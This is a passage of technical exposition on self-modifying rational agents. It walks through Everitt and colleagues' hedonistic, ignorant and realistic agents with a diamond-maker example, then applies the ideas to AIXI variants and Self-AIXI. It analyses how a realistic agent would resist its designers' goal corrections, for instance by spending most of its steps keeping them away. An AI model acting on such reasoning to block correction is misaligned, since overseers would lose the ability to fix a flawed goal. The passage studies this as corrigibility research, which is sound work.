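All these researchers edited networks that had no way to object. A capable agent might see the change coming and try to prevent it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analysed a related case, in which each action can also replace the agent's own utility function. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

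$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u(h_k)$$

where $t$ is the current step, $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The formula leaves two things open. The utility function $u$ could be the current one or whichever one the agent will have at step $k$. And the agent may or may not take into account that a new utility function would change its later actions.

For example, suppose an agent gets a utility of 0.5 per step from making diamonds and has ten steps left. It could keep its goal, switch to making emeralds at the same rate, or switch to a goal that is always fully satisfied, which gives a utility of 1 per step, and then do nothing. Ignoring the discount, the three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would value these options as follows.

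| Agent | Judges later steps by | Foresees that a new goal changes its actions? | Keep diamonds | Switch to emeralds | Always satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | No | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current goal | Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent installs the goal that is always satisfied. The ignorant agent is indifferent to which goal it has, because it expects to go on making diamonds whatever happens, so it might also damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it requires any rewrite to be a strict improvement by its current standards. Everitt and colleagues proved that even without that condition, every change a realistic agent makes to itself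 is harmless by the standards of its original goal, no matter how it breaks ties.

The same property is a problem for designers who made a mistake in the original goal. Everitt and colleagues prove their theorems only for changes that the agent makes to itself, but they expect a realistic agent to resist changes by its designers too. The diamond maker could spend nine of its ten steps keeping the designers away and still expect a utility of 0.5, which is more than it would get after the switch to emeralds.

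AIXI is one of the ignorant agents. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter describe it as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Every later maximum in its formula uses the current bracket of rewards, so the formula cannot represent a future in which AIXI wants something else. They don't discuss changes of goal, but it seems to follow that AIXI would have no reason to protect its goal as such. It could still resist a change, because some environment programs may predict that after the designers open the machine, the robot will move in ways unrelated to AIXI's actions. If those programs carry enough weight, AIXI will avoid the designers for the same reason it would avoid a broken motor.

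AIXItl rates each policy program as if that program will stay in control, so it is ignorant in the same sense. AIQI may be closer to the hedonistic agent, because it learns to predict whatever return its history records, and after a change of goal the history would record returns under the new goal. After several such changes, an AIQI agent might learn to seek changes that make high returns easy to get.

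This suggests that AIXI would accept a new goal because it doesn't understand itself as part of the world, which is the same flaw that makes it unrealistic. Researchers who want to repair this flaw are looking for agents that do. Self-AIXI has a model of itself. If it learned that a visit from its designers changes how it acts, and still judged the future by its current goal, it would meet the definition of a realistic agent and have a reason to keep them out. One agent in Everitt and Hutter's 2019 grid world had no such reason and let its user correct it, because its designers had made it plan as if its reward function would never change.

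Retargeting the search throughout training, as Wentworth suggests, may also help, because designers would make the first changes while the agent was still too weak to stop them. But each change would also give the agent another chance to learn that the designers alter its goals.
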